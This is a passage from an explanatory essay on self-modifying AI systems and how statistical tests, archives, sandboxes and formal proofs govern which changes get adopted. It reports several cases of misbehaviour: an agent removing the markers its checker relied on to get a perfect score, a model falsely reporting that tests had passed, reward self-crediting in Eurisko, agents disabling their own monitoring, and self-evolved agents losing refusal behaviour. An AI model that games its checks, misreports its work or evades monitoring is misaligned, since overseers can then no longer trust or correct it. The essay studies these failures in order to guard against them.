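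If δ is 5%, the allowance is 2.5% for the first candidate, 0.83% for the second and about 0.0005% for the hundredth. The editing tool's result had a 3.3% chance of arising by luck, so the tool would fail even if it were the first candidate.

These shrinking allowances keep the total risk below 5% however many tests the system runs, which answers the claim that repeated small risks must eventually end in failure. At a constant risk of 1% per change, a thousand changes would make failure almost certain. To stay within the allowances, the system must demand stronger evidence with each test. But the guarantee covers only one kind of failure, adopting a change that doesn't raise the declared measure. Damage to a system's goals, which worried Fallenstein, counts only if the measure detects it.

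### The price of a two-point gain

For one simple test, *Statistical Gödel Machines* gives a number of paired tasks that is always enough:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the candidate's true gain, and β is the chance of rejecting the candidate by mistake. Suppose the gain is two percentage points, δ is 0.05, and the designers want an 80% chance of accepting the candidate, so β is 0.2.

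For the first candidate, α₁ = 0.025. The square roots are 1.92 and 1.27, their sum squared is about 10.2, and 2/μ² is 5,000, so about 51,000 paired tasks are enough. For the hundredth candidate, α₁₀₀ is about 0.000005, the first square root rises to 3.50, and the number of tasks rises to about 113,000. The allowance shrank by a factor of 5,050, but the number of tasks only slightly more than doubled, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of tasks.

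These figures are high because the test allows for the largest possible variation between tasks. If the two versions get different results on only 18% of tasks, as they did for the editing tool, a standard paired test needs about 3,500 tasks for the first candidate and 12,400 for the hundredth.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its working coding agents on 60 to 200 SWE-bench tasks, far fewer than even the lower figures. With the same 18% disagreement and a 5% limit for a single test, 60 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 13 points, and 200 tasks a gain of about 7. The average edit in the system's main run raised the score by 1.1 points. Tests of this size can guide a search, but they can't certify most individual changes. They are much better evidence for the total improvement, because a lucky choice among 80 agents couldn't explain a rise of 30 points on 200 tasks.

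### Trials of the budget

The clearest experiment in *Statistical Gödel Machines* uses a program that estimates areas under curves and can change how finely it divides each curve. There were only 36 curves and seven settings, so the researchers knew the true effect of every change. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds. When the program adopted changes based on eight quick trials alone, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that made it worse. With certificates, none of the 2,000 runs did. But the average final success rate was only slightly higher with certificates (77.7%, compared with 75.8% without them), and they took about nine times as many evaluations.

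Testing each candidate at 5%, with no limit on the total risk, also led to no false adoptions and used slightly fewer resources, so the shared budget wasn't responsible for that success. In a version of the task that required greater accuracy, even the quick trials led to no false adoptions.

In simulations with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful changes, the budget cut the share of runs with a false adoption from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect. The system also rejected more useful changes, so it ended with a lower score in all four settings. When the largest available gains were small, it adopted 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 under the separate 5% tests.

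Small gains are hard to prove with limited data. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, and each test is limited to 512 comparisons. The test in these simulations would accept the candidate 29% of the time at a 5% limit, but only 5% of the time if it were the tenth candidate under the budget. No test with the tenth candidate's allowance and the same data could accept it more than 15% of the time. If the limit on comparisons per test never increases, a system using this budget will make only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

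Hu and Tang found a similar drawback with real language models. In their main study, none of the stricter adoption rules did better over whole runs than keeping any change that raised the score. On one task, a standard 5% significance test gave up 7 points of real improvement with one model and 12 with another. A strict rule makes most sense where a bad change would do serious harm or be hard to undo. For low-risk, reversible changes, the improvements it rejects may outweigh the harm it prevents.

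*Statistical Gödel Machines* also reports a short run with a real image classifier. The system adopted the first candidate, which had been trained further at a lower learning rate, after it was right on 3,941 images that the current model got wrong and wrong on 954 that the current model got right. The second candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system rejected it. On a separate set of images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the model the system kept.

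### When the range of designs keeps growing

An agent that changes its architecture can also change what it is able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, asked when such changes make success on the available data a less reliable guide to success on new data.

The amount of testing needed depends on capacity, the largest number of examples that a family of designs can label in every possible way. Suppose a program sorts numbers into two classes according to whether a polynomial is positive. Polynomials of degree up to d have capacity d + 1. With a degree of 999, the program can fit any labels on 1,000 examples, even labels chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned anything. If an agent raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, each change will appear to help, but the agent will eventually be able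 to fit any labels on its examples.

Wang and colleagues considered all the predictors an agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes. They proved that learning comes with a guarantee for every source of data if and only if this collection has limited capacity. If it does, a large enough sample gives an accurate estimate of how well every predictor in the collection performs, all at once. Otherwise, for any sample size there is some source of data on which the agent can fit the sample and still do badly on new examples.

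They proposed a rule with two conditions. The new design must belong to a family of limited capacity that the designers chose before seeing the test data, and its test error must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest gap between test error and true error anywhere in the family, and τ is the improvement the designers want to guarantee. Then

true error of new ≤ test error of new + ε ≤ test error of old − ε − τ ≤ true error of old − τ.

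Since ε covers the entire family, the agent can use the same test set for any number of changes.

Unlimited growth removes the guarantee, but learning can still succeed. Large neural networks often generalise well despite their enormous capacity, for reasons that worst-case theory doesn't capture. The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied could have written almost any training program, but another agent could usually match their results from a description of 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words). Nobody has a practical measure of capacity for a language-model agent that can write arbitrary code, so the two-condition rule is hard to apply to one. Certificates from fresh data don't need such a measure, because each covers a single frozen candidate.

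### Repairing failures without losing successes

Many agents look for improvements by studying tasks they have failed, and a repair can break something that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out when a change to a scaffold is still worth adopting:

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The overall gain from a change is at least L − (1 − Z) × D, where L is what the change adds to the overall score through tasks the agent used to fail, Z is the agent's failure rate, and D is the average size of the change in performance on tasks it used to solve. If an agent fails 40% of its tasks and L and D are both 5 points, the overall gain is at least 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2 points. Cai and colleagues based an adoption rule on this by setting limits on L and D and subtracting a margin for measurement error. If the margins are right for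 every adopted change, the total gain is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

The rule also limits how far an agent can improve, because it always counts the largest permitted D as a loss, even if the candidate has broken nothing. With a limit of 5 points and perfect measurement, it can't approve any further change once an agent solves about 95% of its tasks. A second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can approve changes beyond that point. But Cai and colleagues proved that in the worst case, halving the remaining room for improvement at least doubles the number of trials any reliable method needs. With their own method, the number roughly quadruples.

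They also generated 288 modified scaffolds for data-science programming. On repeated tests, about a third appeared to meet the target for improvement, but only two of these had passed the original validation on 48 tasks. Some of the others had probably been lucky in the repeated tests, but for one of them, further runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on the tasks used. In the original validation, this candidate's repairs had added an estimated 15 points or so, but 48 tasks were enough to confirm only 3.8, and the rule required 5. When a system like this stops improving, adding tests may help more than finding better ideas.

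### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to exactly what the system froze and tested. The image classifier's certificate covers a single trained network, so it doesn't establish that lowering the learning rate would help in another training run. Showing that would take many runs with different random starting points.

A test also covers only the declared measure. A candidate can solve more tasks while costing ten times as much to run. Designers can also check that each candidate is not much worse in other respects, but the small losses they permit add up. If each of 20 changes is allowed to make the agent up to 1 point less reliable, the total loss could reach 20 points without any test failing. Jean Feng and colleagues studied this problem, known as "bio-creep", in medical software in 2021. Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the latest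 one, helps prevent it.

A certified gain can disappear if conditions change after the test. Suppose a candidate has a certified gain of two points over the old version, and its users then replace 2% of their tasks with a new kind that only the old version can do. The candidate gains 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points on the familiar tasks and loses 2 on the new ones, so it is now 0.04 points worse overall.

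Finally, a certificate compares the two versions only as they are now, not what each might become. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because the agent's own score predicts this poorly. Cai and colleagues constructed a case in which a genuine improvement leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable change. To include all later effects, as the original Gödel machine's proofs had to, researchers would have to run a full search from each version and repeat the comparison many times. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000, so a single comparison would cost $44,000 at that price.

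## What harm can a change do that its tests do not show?

A change can earn a perfect score without fixing the fault that the score is meant to measure. This happened in a side experiment where Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to make its agents more truthful about their work, rather than better at programming. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long record of earlier steps to read, it sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, the false results then misled the agent because they became part of what it read next.

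To detect this, the agents' code wrote markers into the log at every real tool call. If the markers also turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating the log. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for a log free of imitation. If the log was clean, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

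Over 150 rounds, one line of agents raised its score to 1.67 by keeping better records of real tool calls and deleting invented ones from the model's text. Another agent reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers the checker looked for, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

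The researchers noticed this because the archive records every edit and they read this one. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", and that may have been its only purpose. Even so, the search favours high-scoring agents as parents, whatever the reason for their scores.

Hiding the checking functions from agents while they modified themselves gave some protection. Zhang and colleagues found that cheating was more common when agents could see the functions. But the functions relied on markers that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could still disable the checker by changing that code.

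Tests can miss harm in four ways. The measure can be flawed, a change can destroy a property nobody tested, many acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one, and the code can become too hard for people to follow. Requiring a justification in advance helps with some of these much more than with others.

### When the measure is wrong

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb. It gave each rule a worth of up to 1,000, and a rule could gain worth from the discoveries credited to it. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a new rule, H59, whose worth quickly rose to 999. When Lenat examined the rule, he couldn't at first see why it was so good. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable discovery.

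Eurisko kept producing new rules, and any rule that credited itself with other rules' successes was likely to be rated highly. George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that one such rule "had learned how to cheat", but the rule didn't need to learn this to get a high rating.

The flawed measure can also be a person's opinion. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past cases and their customer ratings. Its behaviour on ten test requests was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It went on to use refunds to get high ratings.

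Requiring a proof that the score would rise would not have prevented any of this. The proof for the missing markers is short. The checker reports imitation only if it finds a marker, and the new code never writes one for the model to copy, so the checker will report less imitation. A Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could therefore have made the same change. Requiring a written rationale would not have helped much either, since tidying up a log format is a good reason to edit code.

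Testing the explanation for the change would probably have caught the problem. If the model had stopped inventing tool calls, the results it reported should match the commands the sandbox had run. The researchers could check this without the markers, and the agent with the perfect score should fail that check. Requiring a reason helps here only if the reason must explain why the change fixes the fault, not why it raises the score.

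### When nobody tested what was lost

A change can also bring a real improvement and do damage elsewhere. Several groups have looked for such damage by giving self-modifying agents safety tests whose results did not affect which changes the agents kept.

Shao and colleagues let one coding agent save strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks, and used a search program to rearrange another's workflow. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes from harmless tasks. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) had three small models train themselves on reasoning problems. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) built a simulated personal assistant that could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools, and compared it with a copy that couldn't.

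| Study | What changed | Safety measure | Without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Coding agent's workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of a web agent using GPT-4o | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memory of a web agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
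| Liu and colleagues | Weights of three small models | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | About 70–75% |
| Das and colleagues | Assistant's instructions, memory or tools | Safety tests failed | 24.3% | 32.2% |

Das and colleagues also report a much larger gap, in which the assistants that changed themselves failed 316 of 720 tests and the copies that didn't change failed none. A gap that large is unlikely in ordinary use, because their program had rewritten the tests to find cases where the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one did not. The figures in the table are a fairer comparison because they cover every version of the tests that the program tried, although these tests also came from a search for failures.

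Zhao and colleagues found that memory made all seven models they tested less safe on all three sets of safety tests. This is surprising, because the agents' weights stayed the same and their notes came only from harmless tasks. They found that the notes contained instructions for completing tasks but rarely for when to refuse. An agent that reads three sets of instructions for completing a task is more inclined to complete the next one, even if it shouldn't.

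A longer prompt can also change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. In this experiment, the GPT-4o agent carried out 51% of harmful requests with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions. Because 38% is close to the original 37%, the increase came from the content of the notes.

Some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without the notes and unsafely with them. In a simulated household, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the notes corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the notes, the agent had been safe only because it couldn't get its commands to work.

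The workflow in Shao and colleagues' experiment also looked safe. It made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into one answer, which is a sensible way to write better programs. But when the request was for malicious software, the last step favored the more detailed attempt. In one case, it passed over a harmless imitation that only printed messages and chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server.

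Shao and colleagues also found that agents created or reused tools unsafely in about two-thirds of their tests. They did not compare these agents with agents that solved each task from scratch, so the result shows that language models often write insecure code, but not that keeping the tools made the agents less safe.

Justifying the benefit of these changes would not have revealed the harm, because many of the benefits were real. In the 720 selected tests, Das and colleagues' assistants completed 340 tasks after changing themselves, while the unchanged copies completed 257. To catch the harm, somebody would have had to ask instead for a justification that the change preserves some particular property.

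Sometimes a review or a proof could easily catch such harm before the change is made. One of the assistants wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to, when hiding them should have been the default. A reviewer who asked what the tool reveals by default could have found the fault quickly, and a proof about the code could have ruled it out. In an older example, Eurisko tried to save time by replacing uses of a slow equality test in its own code with a faster test that sometimes gives a different answer. Lenat reported that most of these replacements were bugs. A requirement to prove that the new code gave the same answers as the old would have blocked those bugs.

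The notes are much harder to deal with. Each one is accurate and harmless by itself, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would approve them all. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour got worse as it retrieved more notes for each task. A justification would have to cover how the whole collection affects a language model's willingness to refuse, and nobody knows how to prove anything useful about that.

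### Small losses that add up

The models that Liu and colleagues studied lost most of their caution in the first 200 steps of training, when the share of harmful requests they refused fell by 15 to 20 percentage points. The test contained 520 requests, so the number refused fell by an average of about half a request per step. No test of that size could detect such a small loss, so an adoption rule that compared each version only with the previous one would have approved nearly every step.

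Comparing each version with the original model, the remedy already mentioned for bio-creep, would have worked better. If the decline was steady, the models would have refused at least 20 fewer requests than the original after only 50 steps, which is hard to put down to chance. Shao and colleagues saw the same gradual decline when they tested two self-training models every ten steps.

The argument that small risks accumulate over many changes holds only if nothing repairs the damage. Nothing repaired it in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where the rate of unsafe behaviour rose early and then levelled off, and none of the models returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

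Requiring a justification for each step can still let this happen. If the justification only has to show that a step does no *serious* harm, all 500 steps might pass. Proving that each step does no harm at all would be enough, but nobody can prove this about an update to a language model's weights. A more practical approach is to limit how far the model can move from the original across all the steps. Liu and colleagues did this by keeping a set of internal features linked to refusals, less than 2% of the total, close to their original values during training.

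Drift could also affect how well a system responds to correction. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. Suppose each edit it makes to its learning procedure slightly weakens the effect of corrections. It may continue to improve at its tasks and pass every test of its present behaviour. People would discover the change only when they tried to correct a mistake and the system hardly responded.

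So far the evidence for this danger is an argument and a small artificial experiment, not an observation of a working system. Developers could still test for it now by giving a copy of each new version a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes, including on examples outside the batch.

### When people can no longer follow the code

Zhang and colleagues worry that repeated self-modification could produce programs too complicated for people to understand or control. This mechanism has less evidence behind it than the other three. The team's own agents mostly made changes that a programmer could read, and the missing markers were easy to see in a single edit. H59 puzzled Lenat for a while, but careful monitoring revealed what it did.

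Faults inside tools can be hard to detect. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning and tries to stop harmful responses. With the Kimi K2.5 model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 harmless ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. When the fault is in a tool, the assistant may reason sensibly about using it and still cause harm, so the monitor would need to examine the tool as well.

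A formal proof helps most when the code is too complicated for people to follow, because a small program can still check the proof. Nobody had to read Milawa's more powerful proof checkers to know that they accepted only what the original could prove. A written rationale helps much less in such cases, because people have no good way to check it against the code.

Proof could also make people less careful. Researchers found the missing markers by reading the code, not by testing a property they had already thought of. If developers stop reading code because it comes with a proof, they may miss problems that the theorem doesn't cover.

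### What archives, sandboxes and wider tests can do

People who favour trial and error can reply that none of this requires justifying changes in advance. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access. They kept a complete history of changes, could return to any earlier version and did not release the agents for real use. Under those conditions, the false perfect score wasted some computing time and did little other harm.

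An archive can also save a system from its own mistakes. One of Eurisko's rules was to delete all rules written by the machine, because they were terrible. Luckily, that rule was among the first Eurisko deleted. If the other rules had been deleted instead, a saved copy would have let Lenat restore them.

The studies of lost caution support this reply, since researchers discovered those losses by testing. The agents became less safe because nobody used the safety tests to decide which changes to keep. A developer can already add a test of refusals to the rule for adopting changes.

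These safeguards limit the harm, but each depends on conditions that may not hold. An archive helps only if somebody reads it. A reader would notice a perfect score after two modifications, but probably not a two-point gain among thousands of edits. By the time anyone notices a fault, it may have spread to many later versions.

Returning to an earlier version restores the software but doesn't recover a refund or make disclosed medical records private again. It also discards useful changes made since the fault appeared. Repairing the current version would keep them, but the repairs that Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. After extra safety training, one self-trained model behaved safely on 62.75% of tests, up from 59.5%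 but still below the rate of the model it started from.

A sandbox protects the outside world from a bad change during a trial, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only in circumstances the trial didn't include. One agent in Shao and colleagues' study built a tool for removing personal details from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postcodes, which hadn't mattered in the customer data but can be enough to identify a patient.

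Wider tests catch more harms, but only in properties that somebody has thought to include. They can also make a system too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep notes of requests they had refused, the agents became safer but also started refusing harmless requests. A test of refusals therefore needs a matching test of ordinary helpfulness. If both tests help decide which changes are adopted, the search may favour changes that exploit flaws in either one.

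The tests themselves may not be trustworthy. Roesner and Kohno (2026) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that corrupted test material can lead self-modifying agents to write insecure code, and that the effect often persists even after the agents improve themselves using clean tests.

The system must also be unable to change these safeguards. Lenat found it very hard to prevent tricks like H59's because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two more recent cases of this problem, which OpenAI disclosed that October.

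## Can proof protect what matters while trial and error finds the improvements?

A self-improving system can use tests to decide whether a change is useful, and proofs only to show that the change keeps certain properties, such as a limit on which files an agent can write to. Lenat protected some of Eurisko's code by preventing the program's rules from changing it, but this also stopped the program from improving that code. If a system instead had to prove that each change keeps the required properties, it could change even its most sensitive code.

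### Why a limit is easier to prove than an improvement

Suppose the coding agent must never change a file outside its project folder. Before it adopts a new editing tool, it has to prove that

for every possible sequence of outputs from the language model, the scaffold changes files only inside the project folder.

The proof could go as follows:

1. Only one function in the scaffold, *save*, can change a file.
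2. *Save* works out where the file really is, following any shortcuts, and stops if that is outside the folder.
3. The new tool changes files only by calling *save*, and installing the tool doesn't alter *save*.
4. The scaffold therefore can't change a file outside the folder, whatever the model writes.

Covering every possible sequence of outputs makes the proof easier, because the proof can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text. A proof of improvement would require axioms about the model's behaviour that are missing, but this proof doesn't need them.

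If the first version keeps to the limit and every adopted change provably preserves it, all later versions keep to it too, no matter how many changes are made. The risk therefore doesn't grow with each change, as long as the same trusted checker examines every proof. But the checker, the assumptions about the operating system or the choice of property could still be wrong, and any of those faults could affect every change.

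Step 1 is false for many real agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have a tool for running commands, and a command can delete a file without calling *save*. Designers of such agents have to enforce the limit outside the scaffold, in the sandbox or the operating system.

The limit also doesn't restrict what the agent saves inside the folder. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied carried out more harmful requests after reading notes from harmless tasks. A proof could establish that such an agent will save any program it writes in the right folder, but not that it will refuse to write a malicious one. An agent that never writes anything also keeps to the limit, so finding out whether a change is worth having still requires testing.

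A designer would usually test the candidates first, since most fail, and look for proofs only for those that pass. Proving properties of code now takes little enough effort to make this practical. Like a Gödel machine, the system will still miss some good changes because it finds no proof for them.

### Code that comes with a proof

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University introduced proof-carrying code. They wanted an operating system to run a stranger's code at full speed without endangering the rest of the computer. They tried it on packet filters, small programs that pick out the network messages an application should receive. The method has four steps:

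1. The operating system publishes a safety policy. A packet filter may read only the message and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards in its code, so that it always finishes.
2. A standard procedure turns the filter's code into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the code follows the policy.
3. The filter's author attaches a proof of the statement.
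4. The operating system works out the statement again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes it.

The filter's author does the hard part, which is finding the proof that the filter is safe. Checking the proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran with no further safety checks. This works even if the author is untrustworthy, because any code that passes the check is safe, even if somebody has altered it. The safety policy doesn't cover whether the filter picks out the right messages, but users can find that out by trying it.

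*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) extends the idea to programs that modify themselves while they run. Some programming languages of the 1980s let a program change its own interpreter, the program that carries out its instructions. It was very hard to prove anything about these languages. For example, a program that can inspect its own code can respond differently to "2 + 2" and "4", so a programmer can't safely replace one with the other.

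Amin's remedy has three parts. The *substrate* is the system that changes, the *gate* is a small trusted checker, and the *proposer* supplies a change and the evidence the gate requires. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it.

In Amin's main example, the substrate is an interpreter with a rule for applying the first item in an expression to the rest. The expression (+ 1 2) applies addition to 1 and 2, which gives 3. But (2 3 4) normally makes no sense, because 2 is a number, not an operation. One proposed change makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The change comes with a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a "conservative extension" of the old one, which means roughly that every program that gave a result before still gives the same one. The gate checks the proof and admits the change.

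Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would give 6. No proof exists that this change is a conservative extension, so the gate rejects it before it can affect the running program.

The gate can change too. Amin's system is a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the one below. Each gate's policy sits one level up, and a change to that policy has to pass the gate at that level.

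This example is very different from a learning agent. A policy of conservative extension would also block most bug fixes, since a fix changes a result the program already gives. A coding agent could limit the policy to parts that already behave correctly.

Even a change that passes the gate can do harm. Before the extension, a programmer who forgot the plus sign and wrote (2 3 4) got an error, but now the program returns 24 with no warning. If a security check relied on the program stopping at such errors, the extension could weaken that check. Amin also leaves open which systems and gates can work together, and what logic can support repeated changes of this kind. The difficulty with Löb's theorem arose in a similar situation, when a system had to rely on proofs that a new checker would accept later.

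### Agents that a proof checker scores

A proof checker can also score a system that improves by trial and error. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built an agent that proves theorems in Lean. The agent can rewrite its instructions, tools and way of working, as well as the procedure that proposes rewrites. A fixed program around the agent, called the trusted runtime, determines which theorems it has proved.

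The runtime has Lean recheck the agent's proof against the original theorem and ignores whatever the agent's code reports about its own success. It rejects any proof that uses "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step, or contains commands that could swap in an easier theorem. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process, on a copy of the files. An agent that only appears to succeed therefore scores nothing, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by leaving out the markers.

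The score is only as reliable as the parts of Lean it depends on. Some of the better agents began by trying *native_decide*, a command that proves a statement by compiling and running a program. Lean's small core accepts the program's result without checking each step, so a bug in the much larger compiler could cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

Lean checks the agent's proofs, but nothing proves that an edit makes the agent better at finding them. The system chooses edits by counting how many problems each version solves. Over 15 rounds, it produced up to three new agents per round and tested each on 76 problems. The problems stayed the same in one run and got harder as the agents improved in another. Whenever the best agent solved more than 30% of the problems, the system replaced up to six problems that every agent in the round had solved. It moved to a harder level only once the best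 agent had solved at least 70% of the problems at the current level.

| Agent | Share of 244 unseen problems solved |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent, fixed problems | 32.0% |
| Best agent, problems that got harder | 45.1% |
| Goedel-Architect, which people designed | 99.2% |

About four-fifths of the gain came by the second round, when the best agent had reached 38.9%. The advantage of harder problems is less certain than it looks in the table. Li and colleagues did only one run of each kind. They tested nine agents from one run on the unseen problems but only two from the other, so the first run had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Goedel-Architect uses a different language model, so better design can't account for all of its lead.

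The successful agents mostly learned to read Lean's error messages and try again, and to check that a lemma existed before citing it. Goedel-Architect instead breaks a theorem into lemmas and proves them separately. The self-modifying agents often considered this, and a few tried it, but their versions tended to fail when assembling the lemmas into a complete proof. An exact checker prevents false credit, but here only complete proofs received any credit, so nothing in the scores favored keeping a promising design that only half worked.

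### What has to stay fixed

The trusted runtime is a protected evaluator, and other self-improving systems draw a similar boundary. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the agent that controls a robot stays frozen while a separate procedure edits the text the agent reads. That text contains rules about how to act and facts about the robot's body. Each fact must include a citation to the measurement that supports it, so the system requires a justification for part of each change. It then keeps a change only after trying it in a physics simulator.

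| System | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *Statistical Gödel Machines* | The model, its training procedure or its task code | The evaluator, access to the test data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget |
| Li and colleagues | The agent's instructions, tools, way of working and method of proposing edits | Lean, the scoring and the rules for replacing problems |
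| *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* | The robot's rules and facts, and the method for improving them | The held-out tests and the safety condition |

The record of the error budget needs protection because a system that could reset it would get a new allowance each time. If a system with a 5% budget reset the record before testing each of 40 useless candidates, it would test every candidate at the first test's allowance of 2.5%. If the tests were independent, the system would have about a 64% chance of adopting at least one of them.

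*Statistical Gödel Machines* also rules out using a certificate from the old evaluator to install a new one. Suppose an agent solves 120 of the 200 tasks in the current test, or 60%, and proposes a new test that leaves out 50 tasks it can't do. Its score rises to 120 out of 150, or 80%, though it is no better at anything. A certificate based on one measure gives no evidence about whether another measure is better. If the old test were used to choose between evaluators, those that agree with it would score best, even where it is wrong.

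A change to the evaluator therefore needs its own argument. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that people must be able to test a standard independently of the rule under revision. It adds that a safety limit verified for one version of an evaluator may fail for the next. Designers also have to distinguish a change that people have authorised because they now want something different from one that the system has drifted into.

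Keeping the evaluator fixed has drawbacks. One branch of the Lean agents tried to prove lemmas separately, using tools that started other programs. The runtime forbids starting other programs, which makes cheating harder but here also blocked a potentially useful design. A simplified descendant without those tools solved only 13.2% of its problems.

A fixed test also becomes less informative as agents master it. Li and colleagues partly avoided this by letting the difficulty change while Lean's standard of proof stayed the same. To compare scores across rounds, they gave each set of problems a difficulty factor:

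new factor = old factor × best agent's score on the old set ÷ its score on the new set.

If the best agent solves 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the factor rises by a quarter. But because of the winner's curse, the best agent's score would tend to fall on a second run even if the new problems were no harder, so some of the factor's rise to 3.17 by the end may reflect luck. The 244 unseen problems give a better comparison because they never changed.

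### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much broader use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can allow for some risk:

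in every world that the model allows, the chance of violating the specification is at most ε.

The limit on the coding agent's files is a simple case. The world model describes the operating system, the specification is that no file outside the folder changes, and ε is zero.

A safety proof, like a Gödel machine, needs axioms about the world, but a safety proof can use pessimistic ones. An engineer can show that a bridge is strong enough by assuming heavier traffic than it will ever carry. Similarly, a proof can assume that the language model writes the worst possible output. Pessimistic assumptions are much less useful for proving that a change is an improvement, because the old and new versions may fail equally badly in the worst case.

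Harm is hard to specify outside a computer. The requirement "no patient comes to harm" leaves open which side effects count, over what period, and whether to compare the result with no treatment or with the best available treatment.

The world model can also leave out something important. In a critique published the same year, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody is likely to have models of biology or society detailed enough for strong guarantees, or the measurements those models would need. Bird and Layzell's oscillator, which relied on signals from nearby computers, shows how a search can exploit what a model leaves out. A verifier that modeled only the circuit could have produced a valid proof that wrongly predicted the circuit's behavior.

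Neural networks are also hard to verify. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, such as how a network responds when another aircraft is far away. Each network had 300 hidden units, and some of the proofs took many hours. Language models have billions of weights, and a property such as "refuses harmful requests" has no formal definition that a verifier could use.

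Supporters can answer the last objection by leaving the network unverified and checking each output before it takes effect, as the *save* function does. This works where a computer can model the result of an action, such as a file operation or a robot's movement in a closed cell. It doesn't work for advice to a patient, because the effects depend on what the patient does with it. Supporters also hope that AI will help write better world models, but people would then have to decide whether to trust those models. The programme is currently most useful for simple machines and computer systems, including the sandboxes and access controls that a self-modifying agent needs.

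### People as the adoption rule

A certificate can't be used to authorise a change to the rules that produced it, and a proof can't establish that its specification covers everything people care about. For now, people have to decide whether to change the rules and whether the specification is adequate. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, scientists from China and Western countries proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Taken literally, the proposal covers a coding agent that adds a line to its own instructions as well as a model that trains its successor.

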